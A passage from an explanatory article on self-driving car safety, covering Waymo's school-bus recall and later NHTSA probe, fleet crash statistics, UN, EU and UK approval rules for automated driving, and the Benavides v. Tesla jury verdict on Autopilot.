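American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the problem as traffic violations and does not say what the car detected.

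Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road. The rule about not obstructing buses had not caused this behaviour before, so the change to the prediction software had made an existing rule dangerous.

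Waymo released a software fix for illegal school bus passing between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 systems in December. It believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after the software changes.

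In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations in all. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Later changes may have fixed what the recall did not, but a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

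### Which of these failures were failures of perception

Perception was at fault in only some of these cases.

| Failure | Was perception at fault? |
|---|---|
| Tesla, reduced visibility | Yes. FSD lost or never detected vehicles ahead, and did not detect in time that its cameras were impaired |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Yes. The cars did not recognise the closure signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Perhaps. Waymo names failed recognition, wrong priorities or both |
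| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unknown |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Mostly not. The cars stopped for the bus, then misjudged its intentions and their own priorities |
| Waymo, hidden traffic officer, 2026 | Probably. The car lost sight of somebody it still had to obey |

The last row comes from a second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. A car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. This resembles a lost track. Software needs some form of memory to keep following an officer's directions while the officer is hidden. If the software had kept a record of the officer and the car moved off anyway, the error was in planning. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

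NHTSA does not have to decide whether the school-bus cases are failures of perception or prediction, because a defect in performance is a defect whichever component caused it. Most developers treat judging what a bus is about to do as prediction, a separate step from perception. One could argue that it belongs to perception, since a wrong judgement gives the planner a wrong picture of the road. The description "traffic safety violations" can apply even to an end-to-end network that has no object list.

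Engineers have to determine whether a car failed to recognize something or gave it the wrong priority, because a better camera would not have kept a Waymo car behind a school bus. They also need to know whether later incidents have the same cause as the first. If a company improves recognition when the problem is priorities, incidents may fall for a while only because the cars meet fewer closures.

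### A good average and a recurring blind spot

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November. The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo chose the comparison, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction, of 68%, over fewer miles.

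These figures hardly change when cars drive into construction zones. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 810 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 146. Waymo's two filings on closed lanes describe 24 incidents in 2026. If all 24 had injured somebody, the fleet's total would have been about 170, still 79% fewer than human drivers.

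Cars spend so little time near freeway closures that the average barely reflects how they behave there. It includes millions of uneventful miles on ordinary streets, where the software reacts quickly and is not impaired by alcohol or fatigue. The risk to a road worker behind the cones depends only on how the car behaves at the closure. That behaviour has injured nobody so far, but 11 incidents without a collision in the autumn are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11.

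If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next probably will not, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so several can make the same mistake on the same night, as seven did on 18 May. NHTSA reasoned similarly when it opened the school-bus investigation based on a single media report. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

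A growing fleet can look worse by its number of crashes and better by its crash rate per mile. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year while the fleet's crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). For example, a fleet that drives four times as far and crashes a quarter less often per mile has three times as many crashes.

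Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that ends without contact. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated and said the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. A list of incidents can help investigators decide which situations to examine, but without the distance driven, it can't show whether robotaxis do these things more often than people.

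Under American defect law, NHTSA mainly considers whether an identifiable problem, such as a blind spot in perception, poses an unreasonable risk. A good record elsewhere does not rule out a defect. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. How often a problem occurs does matter to some extent, as the closure of the Tesla braking investigation shows.

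If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as a whole, a freeway ban based only on their blind spots moves some passengers into more dangerous cars. The published 82% figure does not show whether they are safer there, because it covers all roads and most of the driving was probably on city streets. The ban also protects road workers, who face the risk from driverless cars without getting the safer ride. A restriction limited to closed lanes would avoid this trade-off, but the car would have to recognise a closure to comply.

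### What approval rules ask of perception

European countries and many others use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The authority therefore has to decide in advance how well a system must perceive the road. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations.

**Supervised systems.** UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The maker has to explain what the system can detect and its limits, but much of the regulation concerns the driver. The car must monitor whether the driver stays engaged and give escalating warnings if not. The maker also has to guard against overreliance and give drivers accurate information about the system. Much of NHTSA's July letter to Tesla addresses the same issues, but NHTSA sent it when more than three million cars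 were already on the road.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, took effect in 2021 for motorway systems at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The minimum distance at which the car must be able to detect what is ahead rises from 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h to 150 m for one that may drive at 130 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second, a car can stop within these distances by braking at about 3.7 and 4.9 m/s² respectively, well short of an emergency stop.

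Regulation 157 also requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and to respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the user. Failure to detect such conditions is close to what NHTSA alleges against Tesla, but under Regulation 157 the car itself must also act on them. Under another clause, a single perception error that occurs without any fault should not cause a hazardous event. To comply, a manufacturer will usually need some redundancy or a tracker that can bridge short gaps in detection. The clause offers little protection when every sensor misses a lorry for several seconds.

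**Driverless systems in the EU.** The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to detect and respond to anything relevant to driving within their operational design domain, including roadworks on motorways. The regulation combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, and requires reports on vehicles in service. As adopted in 2022, it allowed only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of each type per year.

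It also suggests a target average of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from driving data alone. Waymo's 270 million miles amount to about 14 million hours at an average of 30 km/h. Approval authorities therefore have to rely mostly on the safety analysis, which may leave out situations such as a construction zone.

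In January 2026 a UN working party backed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and submitted it for a vote that June. The draft relies less on fixed distances than Regulation 157. The manufacturer presents a safety case, an authority or auditor checks it along with the company's safety management, and the manufacturer keeps monitoring its cars after release. This suits a robotaxi, which encounters too many kinds of object for any table of detection ranges to cover. But approval then depends heavily on how well the auditor understands the evidence.

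Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car that drives past stopped school buses could fail this requirement even if it never hit anyone. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver's because it excludes drunk and reckless drivers. The government planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

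Approval before sale would not necessarily have caught Waymo's failures. A software update introduced the school-bus problem years after the first driverless rides, and the construction-zone problem remained after a correction that Waymo had tested. An authority that approves a vehicle type also has to decide which updates need a new examination. To help catch problems that appear after approval, the EU and UN rules require makers to monitor and report, which makes them more like the American system.

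### How a Florida jury divided the blame

Regulators decide whether a system may stay on the road, while courts decide who pays after a crash and, in a supervised car, can divide the fault between the driver and the maker.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

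In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that Autopilot's design was defective and Tesla's warnings were inadequate. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

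Under the verdict, a driver's duty to supervise does not end the maker's responsibility. The jury held McGee mainly responsible but still found that Tesla should have designed the system differently for drivers who behave as he did. Engineers reach a similar conclusion when they treat a Level 2 driver's inattention as foreseeable misuse. The percentages measure blame, which another jury could divide differently for the same crash. They do not estimate how often drivers fail to step in.

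A driverless car has no driver to share the fault. Britain has legislated that the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, and that the company behind the system answers to the regulator. Under an earlier act, passed in 2018, the insurer compensates the victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. An injured person therefore does not have to prove that a camera missed a lorry, but the insurer may have to prove it to recover the money from the maker.
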